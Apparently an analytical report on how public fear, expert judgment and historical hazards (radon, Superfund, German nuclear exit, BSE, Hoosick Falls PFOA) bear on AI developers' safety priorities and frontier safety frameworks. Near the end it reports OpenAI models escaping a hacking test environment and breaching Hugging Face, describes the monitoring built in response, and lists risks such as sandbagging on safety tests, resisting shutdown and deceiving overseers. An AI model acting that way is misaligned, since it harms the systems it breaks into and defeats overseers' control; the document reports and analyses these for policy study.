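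Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to become more worried.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
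|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so the differences in the table weren't just due to some people having more room to change their estimates. One likely explanation is that the experts had heard the arguments before. The 20% of experts who became less worried were only two people, far too few to show that the discussion reassures experts in general.

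This event is a reason not to assume that more information will calm people down. Newcomers became more worried, and more confident in their answers, after an hour that began with the case for worry. A talk by a sceptic might have moved them the other way. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and no follow-up, so they can't show how much of the change came from the arguments, or whether it lasted. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

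The audience was unusual even before the talk. Its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard version also asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Because these people came to a talk about extinction on a weekday evening, developers can't use their answers to judge how afraid the public is.

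Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran something closer to a true experiment with 111 AI experts, of whom about two thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: a summary of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic scenario about the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

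None of the readings had a statistically significant effect, but experts may still be open to argument. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest change. A few pages may also be too little to change the mind of someone who has worked on AI for years.

Field thinks some experts doubt catastrophic risks because they don't know the safety literature. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

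But experts who already take the danger seriously are more likely to read about it, so their familiarity could result from their concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also fairly weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded, so people with strong views on AI safety may be overrepresented.

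### What people notice and miss

The public may know a lot about some failures of AI and very little about others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone who is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, someone asks for fun places to visit and receives a real person's address, email and phone number.

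The researchers wrote 24 scenarios based on 12 kinds of failure, many of them taken from reported incidents. Each participant read one scenario, which either included the failure or described only what the user was trying to do. This let the researchers see which problems people could anticipate as well as which they recognised.

Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how developers build and release a model, such as improper data collection. Li and colleagues also found that people thought of a wide range of risks when given a concrete situation, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know about only a few.

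A lack of public fear is therefore poor evidence that a risk is small, especially if the cause is hidden inside the company. Li and colleagues recruited their sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These participants may be more comfortable with technology than the average American, and could notice more than most people. The survey had 48 versions with about 20 people for each, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than the result for any single scenario.

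### Public attention and a developer's budget

In three survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim, sometimes made by critics of AI developers, that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, such as bias and misinformation. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different kinds of headlines about AI, including some about catastrophic risks. Those headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

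Random assignment and a large sample make this much stronger evidence about the effect of messages than the Harvard survey. But it measures only what people say soon after reading headlines. Months of news coverage about extinction could have a different effect, particularly if editors drop stories about bias to make room for it.

The experiments also can't show whether work on catastrophic risks takes resources away from other safety work. People can worry about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but researchers have limited time. A developer could therefore do less work on immediate harms even if public concern about them never fell, for instance if executives moved staff to whichever risk was in the headlines that month.

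## The record from other hazards when public and experts disagreed

Experiments can help explain why people disagree about a risk, but they rarely show who is right. For older hazards, enough time has passed to settle some of these disputes. Governments have sometimes spent heavily on risks that frightened the public while larger ones got little attention. They have also reassured people whose fears were justified.

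### How a regulator's spending followed public opinion

In February 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, a comparison of the problems it might work on. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the office that ran the comparison, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. The agency divided the problems it dealt with into 31 categories. About 75 of its managers and specialists then spent nine months ranking them, working in four groups that covered cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and losses such as damaged buildings and poor visibility. They ranked the risk that remained under existing controls and did not combine the four rankings.

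The table sets some of their results beside national polling from the time.

| Problem | Risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low (as radiation other than nuclear power) | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
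| Global warming | High for ecology and property, low for health | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The standard example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. EPA's staff thought it was one of the worst health risks they assessed, but the public worried little about it and the agency did little. The staff thought hazardous waste sites were a much smaller risk, but the public worried a lot about them and the agency did a lot. Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's risk estimates.

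The public also put global warming, a danger the staff had noticed, near the bottom of its concerns in 1987. An agency that took its priorities from polls would have had little reason to study it.

The mismatch doesn't prove that EPA was wasting its money. Some risks may have looked small because the agency was already working hard to control them, as Morgenstern accepts for industrial water pollution. But waste sites seemed to pose little risk even where nobody had spent much on them. The rankings also involved more guesswork than the organisers had expected. For toxic air pollutants, the staff had reasonable data on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds more, so they had to guess whether those 30 were typical or the most harmful.

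The staff also left out whether people had chosen a risk, whether it was familiar and whether it fell on them fairly. Values may therefore explain some of the gap between the two rankings, as they probably did when psychologists compared public and expert ratings of 30 hazards.

The staff also did not compare the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that money should move to the neglected problems, because the first steps on any problem, such as research and public information, are usually the most cost-effective. That reasoning supports both a radon programme and a small first project on a feared risk that nobody has studied yet.

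Public fear was only one cause of the mismatch. Congress's audit office, GAO, traced it partly to the dozen or so environmental laws that EPA administered, which gave the agency little freedom to move money between problems. An AI developer sets its own safety budget, so it could correct a mismatch much faster than EPA could, but it could also more quickly shift money toward whatever risks are in the news.

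### What it can cost to follow a fear

Congress set up the Superfund programme in 1980 to deal with hazardous waste sites. *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996) reports that by the 1990s cleaning up hazardous waste was Americans' top environmental concern, and that each clean-up cost $25.7 million on average. For each of 150 sites, the two economists estimated how many cancer cases a clean-up would prevent and compared that number with the cost of the clean-up.

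The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that contamination at half the Superfund sites studied would cause less than a tenth of a cancer case. At 101 of the 145 sites where a clean-up would prevent any cancer, it would cost more than $100 million per case prevented.

The EPA based its decisions on the danger to an individual exposed on the site, although only 14 of the 150 sites had residents. Congress suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters, so in 1986 it also demanded permanent clean-ups, even though containing the waste might have been enough. Some of the expense therefore came from distrust of the government rather than fear of chemicals. AI developers could face similarly rigid demands if the public decides it can't rely on their judgment.

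Reviewing the work in *The Superfund Debate* (Issues in Science and Technology), Probst objects that it weighs the whole cost of each clean-up mainly against the cancers prevented. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often nerve damage from lead. The objection is a good one for those sites, but it probably doesn't justify spending $100 million per cancer case prevented at a site where cancer was the main worry.

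Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, collected published estimates of the costs and benefits of 185 life-saving measures, from cancer screening to pollution controls, and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's summary for NCPA, a think tank, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. The better-known version of this result is that the change would save another 60,200 lives a year.

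The gains are so large because the cost of saving a year of life varies so much between measures. An earlier paper covering 587 measures, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995), reported a median cost per year of life saved of $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. A Superfund clean-up that costs $100 million per cancer case prevented costs $5 million per year of life saved, if preventing a case saves 20 years of life.

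But Tengs and Graham counted savings from programmes that didn't exist. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that EPA had never implemented 79 of them. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 measures as entirely unused, so the total must include imaginary savings from at least 59 rules that were never in force. Tengs suggested that companies might have taken some of these precautions voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this implausible at the costs the study assumed, and most economists would presumably agree.

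Even at face value, the 60,200 deaths are weak evidence about public fear. Only about 5% of the gain came from controls on toxic substances, the category most likely to include popular scares, and more than half came from medicine. Tengs and Graham found no connection between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely the country used it, but they didn't measure public fear, so they can't show that it was the reason for this.

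Germany's exit from nuclear power has a much clearer link to public fear. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and returned to an earlier plan to shut the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about the German electricity system to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

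The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, and hard-coal plants replaced more than half of it. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the published version, which used data up to 2019, so the earlier death toll may also be too high.

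The estimates are rough, partly because the working paper had figures for health damage from only about a tenth of the plants and gave every other plant the figure for the nearest one studied. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, also acknowledges that the benefits of the exit, such as a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, are hard to quantify. But the published paper concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the exit was worth its cost. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit.

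The energy sources that replaced the closed reactors caused the deaths. If wind and solar had filled the whole gap, the closures would have been expensive but would have killed far fewer people. Similarly, when a developer moves engineers to a risk the public fears, any harm would come from the safety work they leave undone.

### A village that tested its water anyway

Officials in Hoosick Falls, a New York village of about 3,500 people, decided that its water didn't need testing, whereas in the Happyville puzzle ten leading experts have tested the water and found nothing wrong.

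Michael Hickey's father died of kidney cancer in 2013 after working for decades at the village's plastics factory. Hickey knew that the factory used Teflon, so he searched online for "Teflon and cancer". He told PFAS Project that he found a connection in about five minutes. Hickey paid a laboratory to test the village's water for PFOA, an industrial chemical that manufacturers had used to make Teflon. In August 2014, he took his concerns to the mayor.

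Two years later, the mayor testified at a state hearing that county and state health officials had told the village it didn't need to test, because nobody regulated PFOA (Borge 2016, *Testimony Provided by Village of Hoosick Falls Mayor David Borge*). The village board tested anyway. The results came back in November 2014 and ranged from 180 to 540 parts per trillion. EPA's unenforceable advisory limit was 400.

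Because the chemical was unregulated, the village kept having trouble getting help. New York's general limit for unregulated substances was 50,000 parts per trillion, so the county wrote that the village was complying with every rule and, for the same reason, wouldn't supply bottled water. According to the Village of Hoosick Falls' *Action Timeline*, the state agency that finances water projects refused to help because communities with regulated chemicals came first.

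EPA's *Hoosick Falls Water Contamination* reports that the agency advised people on 25 November 2015 not to drink the water or cook with it. A week later, the state health department told people in a fact sheet that it expected no health effects. The state classified PFOA, the contaminant, as hazardous in January 2016. Allen (2016), a resident, told a hearing that this was 17 months after the department first heard of the problem. His daughter was less than three months old at the start of that period, and her blood later contained more than twice as much PFOA as his.

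Hickey also suspected that the village had an unusual amount of cancer, but that claim has less support. The Hill Country Observer reports that the state searched 20 years of cancer records and found fewer cases of kidney and testicular cancer than expected. It found a high rate of lung cancer, but no evidence links that disease to PFOA. The newspaper was sceptical because the same department had called the water safe for more than a year. In such a small village, a few cases either way could change the result, so the records neither confirm a cancer cluster nor rule out harm. The residents were right that their water was contaminated, but the records don't show how many people it made ill.

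Despite what happened in Hoosick Falls, EPA's staff may still have been right in 1987 to rank groundwater contamination as a medium or low risk. They were judging the whole country, and a problem can be small nationally but serious in one village. A developer that looked only at the average user could likewise miss dependence on chatbots among a small group who use them all day.

### Reassurance about British beef

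The risk to people was harder to test when British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in 1986. The disease takes years to appear, so a healthy population was weak evidence that beef was safe. In 1989 a group of scientists led by Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

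Ministers and officials spent the next seven years assuring people that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form of the disease has since killed about 180 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips's public inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that the government had not lied to the public. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. Officials had quoted Southwood's advice as if it were settled science and lost sight of his warning.

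Hansard (2001), the record of a House of Commons debate on the inquiry, adds that ministers knew from February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link to human health, and did not tell the public. The debate also covered the inquiry's finding that the government enforced its safety measures badly. Reassurance may have contributed to the poor enforcement, since a slaughterhouse worker who keeps hearing that beef is safe has less reason to remove every piece of a cow's spinal cord.

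The most frightened people were also wrong, at least about the scale. Some scientific projections in the late 1990s allowed for tens of thousands of deaths. If the government had told people "probably safe, but we don't know yet", it would have been closer to the truth than either side and would have had less to retract in 1996.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

If missed warnings like these were common and false alarms were rare, a developer would have good reason to take public fears seriously. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, tried to find out how rare false alarms are. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation.

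They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was not real. The four cases that qualified were the US response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third the evidence was still uncertain, as it was for long-term mobile phone use when they were writing. In the rest, regulators had never acted, or the rule was justified by a different hazard, or it had reduced one risk while increasing another.

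Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Critics of precaution, including Sunstein and Graham, argue that it deprives people of the benefits of whatever it restricts. The Cambridge Network reports the blunter complaint that precaution bludgeons new technologies to death.

The review doesn't fully answer these critics, partly because its definition of a false alarm is so strict. If half the uncertain cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20. The definition also depends on whether a risk was real, not whether the rule was worth its cost. Spending $100 million to prevent one cancer would not count as a false alarm if the chemical did cause cancer.

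The review also leaves out scares that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because no regulator restricted the vaccine, but many parents refused it and measles returned. Such cases matter to a company because it can respond to a scare long before any government does. A developer that treated such a claim as probably true would make the scare worse.

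The four confirmed cases also provide little evidence about what happens when officials give in to public fear, since experts can raise false alarms without public pressure. The public fought the proposed saccharin ban, and health officials promoted the 1976 vaccination campaign, which caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

### Why nobody can simply count the cases

The available lists of cases can't establish whether missed warnings or false alarms are more common. Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from a handful of books and reports, several of them by people who argue that regulators overreact. The European Environment Agency's first volume on the subject, *Late lessons from early warnings*, had the opposite bias, because all its case studies were missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry to suggest false alarms but received no suitable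 examples.

Most dismissed fears come to nothing, and people forget them. Suppose experts dismiss 500 fears and 10 turn out to be justified. Historians write about all 10, but they write about only 5 of the other 490, as examples of hysteria. Someone who reads all 15 histories will think the experts were wrong two-thirds of the time, when they were wrong 2% of the time.

Famous cases of expert error show that the chance of such error isn't zero, but they can't show whether it is 1% or 10%. That difference matters for a safety budget. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 researcher-months, spending 11 of them on dependence instead of 2 made sense only if the chance of expert error was above about 1.8%.

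People also choose cases to win arguments. *Unfinished Business* cautiously compared risks without considering the cost of reducing them, but LSU Law notes that it later became a "cudgel" in the campaign to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental rules. Hoosick Falls got a state hearing because its tests came back positive. A village that tested its water after a similar complaint and found nothing would have had no hearing at which its mayor could testify.

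A fairer count would start from a list of complaints made before the outcomes were known. A researcher could take every complaint about contaminated water that a health department received in one year, find out which ones officials dismissed, and test all the supplies. An AI developer could do the same with its own decisions by having its experts record, whenever they dismiss a public fear, how likely they think the harm is, why, and what evidence would change their minds. After a few years the company would know something about its own error rate, which it can't learn from the history of asbestos or beef.

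### How the missed warnings happened

Even a biased set of cases can show how experts came to be wrong. In Hoosick Falls, officials had no measurements, so they relied on the rules and treated an unregulated chemical as harmless, although regulators had not finished assessing it. Borge complained that EPA had been evaluating PFOA since the 1990s and that about 80,000 known chemicals were still unregulated. Hansen and Tickner found the same mistake in many of the alleged false alarms, where critics had taken a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

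Before a developer relies on its experts' view that a feared risk is small, it should ask whether anyone has looked for the harm. If the company has never studied its heaviest users, not having seen harm is weak evidence that the risk is small.

The people who reassured the public often had something to lose. PreventionWeb summarises cases from the European Environment Agency's second volume in which companies hid or ignored evidence of harm and scientists played it down, sometimes under pressure. In Britain, the ministry in charge of food safety during the BSE crisis was also responsible for supporting farmers. Such interests matter even when nobody is dishonest. The agency's first volume points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable parties, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread widely, so officials who want to avoid trouble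 in the short term tend to wait.

But companies with a stake in the outcome don't always obstruct action on a hazard. Saint-Gobain, which owned a factory near the Hoosick Falls wells, reported the village's test results to EPA even though it believed the law didn't require this. It offered to pay for a filter about three months before the state declared PFOA hazardous. Someone who judged experts only by their employer would have considered the state more reliable than the company.

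Southwood's group reasoned that BSE would probably behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for centuries with no sign that people catch it. This was a sensible guess, but nobody could test it quickly. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes some missed warnings to scientists who are too attached to conventional theories and wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. A developer's experts may rely on similar analogies, for instance by assuming that people will adapt to chatbots as they adapted to calculators.

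Hickey's warning also came from knowledge that the officials lacked, or at least hadn't used. He knew what the factory made and what had happened to his father. Like a teacher who sees pupils give up on problems, he had a specific reason to worry, and a laboratory could check whether he was right.

It is hard to say how much weight any of these features deserves, because missing data and experts with a stake in the outcome are common with new technologies, including harmless ones. To use these features as warning signs, a developer would need to know how often they also accompany groundless fears. Suppose they are present in 80% of missed warnings and 40% of groundless fears. Finding them would then raise the estimated chance of expert error from 5% to about 10%. In the 100-month example, that would justify 18 months of work on dependence instead of 11. If they are present in 80% of both,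 finding them would leave the estimate at 5%.

These cases are more useful for deciding what to do next. When the problem is missing data, a developer can collect some, and Hoosick Falls got its answer about three months after the village decided to test. When the experts have a stake in the result, outsiders can repeat the work. An assumption like Southwood's is harder to deal with because the evidence may take years to arrive. Until it does, a developer can take any precautions that take little effort, check that staff follow them, and repeat the experts' caveat whenever it quotes their conclusion.

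## How AI developers set their risk priorities

Many AI developers publish rules for deciding which severe risks to test for and what to do when a model becomes too dangerous. These frontier safety frameworks are the closest thing to a public list of a developer's priorities. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act outside human control. They rarely cover job loss or dependence on chatbots.

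### OpenAI's five tests

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI focuses most on a short list of "tracked" risks, each of which must meet five criteria. It tests for these risks before every major release and holds back any model that reaches a danger threshold until the model has adequate safeguards.

The table applies the tests to emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for company or comfort so heavily that it harms the user. OpenAI has not published an assessment of dependence against these tests, so the verdicts are a reconstruction.

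| Test | What OpenAI requires | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from an AI capability to severe harm | Probably passes: a user could withdraw from other people, and some isolated users could harm themselves |
| Measurable | A test of the model that closely tracks the potential for severe harm | Probably fails: dependence develops over months and varies between users |
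| Severe | A plausible way for thousands of people to die or suffer grave injury, or for damage to reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
| Net new | Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Fails in most cases |

Dependence on chatbots could be severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold if enough people use them. If a chatbot had 500 million regular users and gravely injured one in 100,000 of them, the 5,000 injuries would meet the threshold. But OpenAI's framework doesn't explain whether a mental-health crisis counts as a grave injury.

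The "net new" test could either include or exclude emotional dependence on chatbots. People were already dependent on gambling and social media in 2021, and a few were attached to early companion chatbots. But none of those products offered convincing conversation to hundreds of millions of people at almost no cost. Under OpenAI's wording, the test also depends on whether the same "threat actor" could have caused the harm before, which fits a terrorist using a new tool much better than a lonely person becoming attached to a chatbot.

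Dependence falls furthest short on the last test because it usually builds up slowly. A developer can notice early cases and change the chatbot before thousands of people come to serious harm. It therefore makes sense to leave dependence off a list of risks that a developer must test for before release, as long as someone monitors users afterwards. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms below the framework's threshold, but the framework doesn't commit the company to monitoring for dependence.

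Job loss might pass the severity test more easily. If five million workers each lost $50,000 in wages, the total would be $250 billion. But job loss would probably also fail the last test, because workers lose jobs over months or years and governments can compensate or retrain them. So the framework could exclude the public's biggest fear even if OpenAI accepted that the harm was enormous.

OpenAI also has a separate list of "research" risks, which don't pass all five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. It includes models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to work out how each risk could lead to harm and to develop better ways to measure it. The list doesn't include dependence, which seems a reasonable candidate because being hard to measure doesn't disqualify a risk.

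OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. When OpenAI assesses which risks to track, it draws on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, but it mentions no role for the general public.

### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI used to track persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do, as a risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided this risk into four levels. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model could sway people as effectively as someone capable of changing a whole country, and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if its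 risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a high persuasion score would have blocked a release just as a high hacking score would.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said the risk didn't meet the framework's criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company said it would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence campaigns (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

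OpenAI didn't say which of the five tests persuasion had failed. Its definition of severe harm had barely changed since 2023, when it already covered hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". OpenAI had also described a critical persuader as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which suggests it didn't consider the harm minor. The more likely problem is that a manipulated election has no obvious death toll or price. The Delphi panel's severity scale placed the global collapse of democracy at its highest level, but OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, injuries and financial damage.

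OpenAI kept the parts of its old persuasion category closest to hacking and loss of control, and dropped the part about public opinion. In 2023 it tested for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords, for example) as part of persuasion. In 2025 both appeared among its research risks, as things an autonomous model might do to carry out an attack or get around its overseers.

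Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two leading developers with access to much the same research had made opposite choices within five months, so expert opinion evidently left them wide discretion.

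Neither company's category clearly covers emotional dependence. A chatbot can make someone dependent without changing their political views, and without anybody intending it.

### Other frameworks and how they score

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new version focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits the company to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic leaves dependence and job loss to other parts of the company.

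*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so some of the shortfall is common to all 12.

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company justifies leaving a risk out. This matters a lot for risks the public fears, because when a developer explains an omission, critics can check its reasons. The total scores combine all the criteria, though, so a low total doesn't show that a company left out risks without giving reasons. The scores are also based on documents, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores, or poorly despite careful work it never describes.

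### What the law puts on the list

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
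- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks within five broad types, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. Dependence could count as either, but a developer has much more freedom to conclude that it doesn't.

California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It lists all four of the European risks, including harmful manipulation, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from another of its frameworks.

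OpenAI has brought manipulation back to its list of risks, but without tiers of danger. It describes three tiers for each of the other risks, although it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It had published four levels of persuasion two and a half years earlier.

OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, because testing how well a model writes does little to predict whether someone will use it to run many fake accounts. The same argument would apply to users' dependence on a model, which also becomes visible when people use it.

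The legal document's threshold for severe harm is lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That doesn't make it easier for dependence to qualify, because if 5,000 people were harmed through separate relationships with a chatbot, each case would probably count as its own incident. OpenAI's definition also allows for other severe harms that are foreseeable and material, so a determined regulator could still argue that dependence qualifies.

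OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The law has therefore had a clearer effect on what OpenAI lists than on what it tests.

### Where the effort seems to go

Published research gives a rough idea of how many people work on each risk, which a framework doesn't reveal. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine technical approaches. They found little or no published work on some approaches, including ways to keep groups of interacting AI systems safe. But they counted only research relevant to large-scale misuse and accidents, so their figures can't show whether the companies neglected dependence or job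 loss.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and identified 1,178 about safety or reliability. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Persuasive and addictive features were among the research gaps.

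Misinformation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were also among the gaps in developers' published research. Experts worry about inaccurate information at least as much as the public does, so this gap is evidence that the research doesn't follow expert concern very closely either. This may be because harms that depend on how people use a product are harder to turn into machine-learning papers.

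Paper counts can also overstate or understate how much a company works on a risk. A product team that stops a chatbot from flattering its users may never write a paper about it, and security researchers often have good reasons to keep their results private. The counts are better evidence of what companies want to discuss publicly than of how they divide their staff.

Team sizes are a more direct measure, but companies rarely disclose them. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how its models affect users and society, had nine members. Anthropic then had more than 2,000 employees, so the team was less than 0.5% of its staff. That share understates Anthropic's work on these subjects, because other staff study AI's effect on the economy and enforce the company's usage rules. Readers also can't compare the team with Anthropic's other safety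 teams unless the company publishes their sizes.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The following month, preliminary tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company introduced in response.

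The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any reasoning they can read for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

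OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this overhead by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If a developer used 30% of its computing power for monitored inference, a 20% overhead on that part would add only 6% to the total. OpenAI hasn't published the actual share of its computing power that goes to monitored inference.

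Even 6% would be a large sum for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Developers can evidently find substantial resources for a risk at short notice when they consider it urgent.

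The monitoring checks whether models misbehave during training and testing, so it would do little to help a customer who talks to a chatbot all night. Checking customers' conversations for signs of dependence would require different detectors and raise harder questions about privacy.

### A disputed reorganisation

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team was responsible for assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody seems to have lost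 their job.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the company had not disbanded the team, and that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both agree that OpenAI has assigned different risks to different leaders, so they may mostly disagree about whether those people still form a team.

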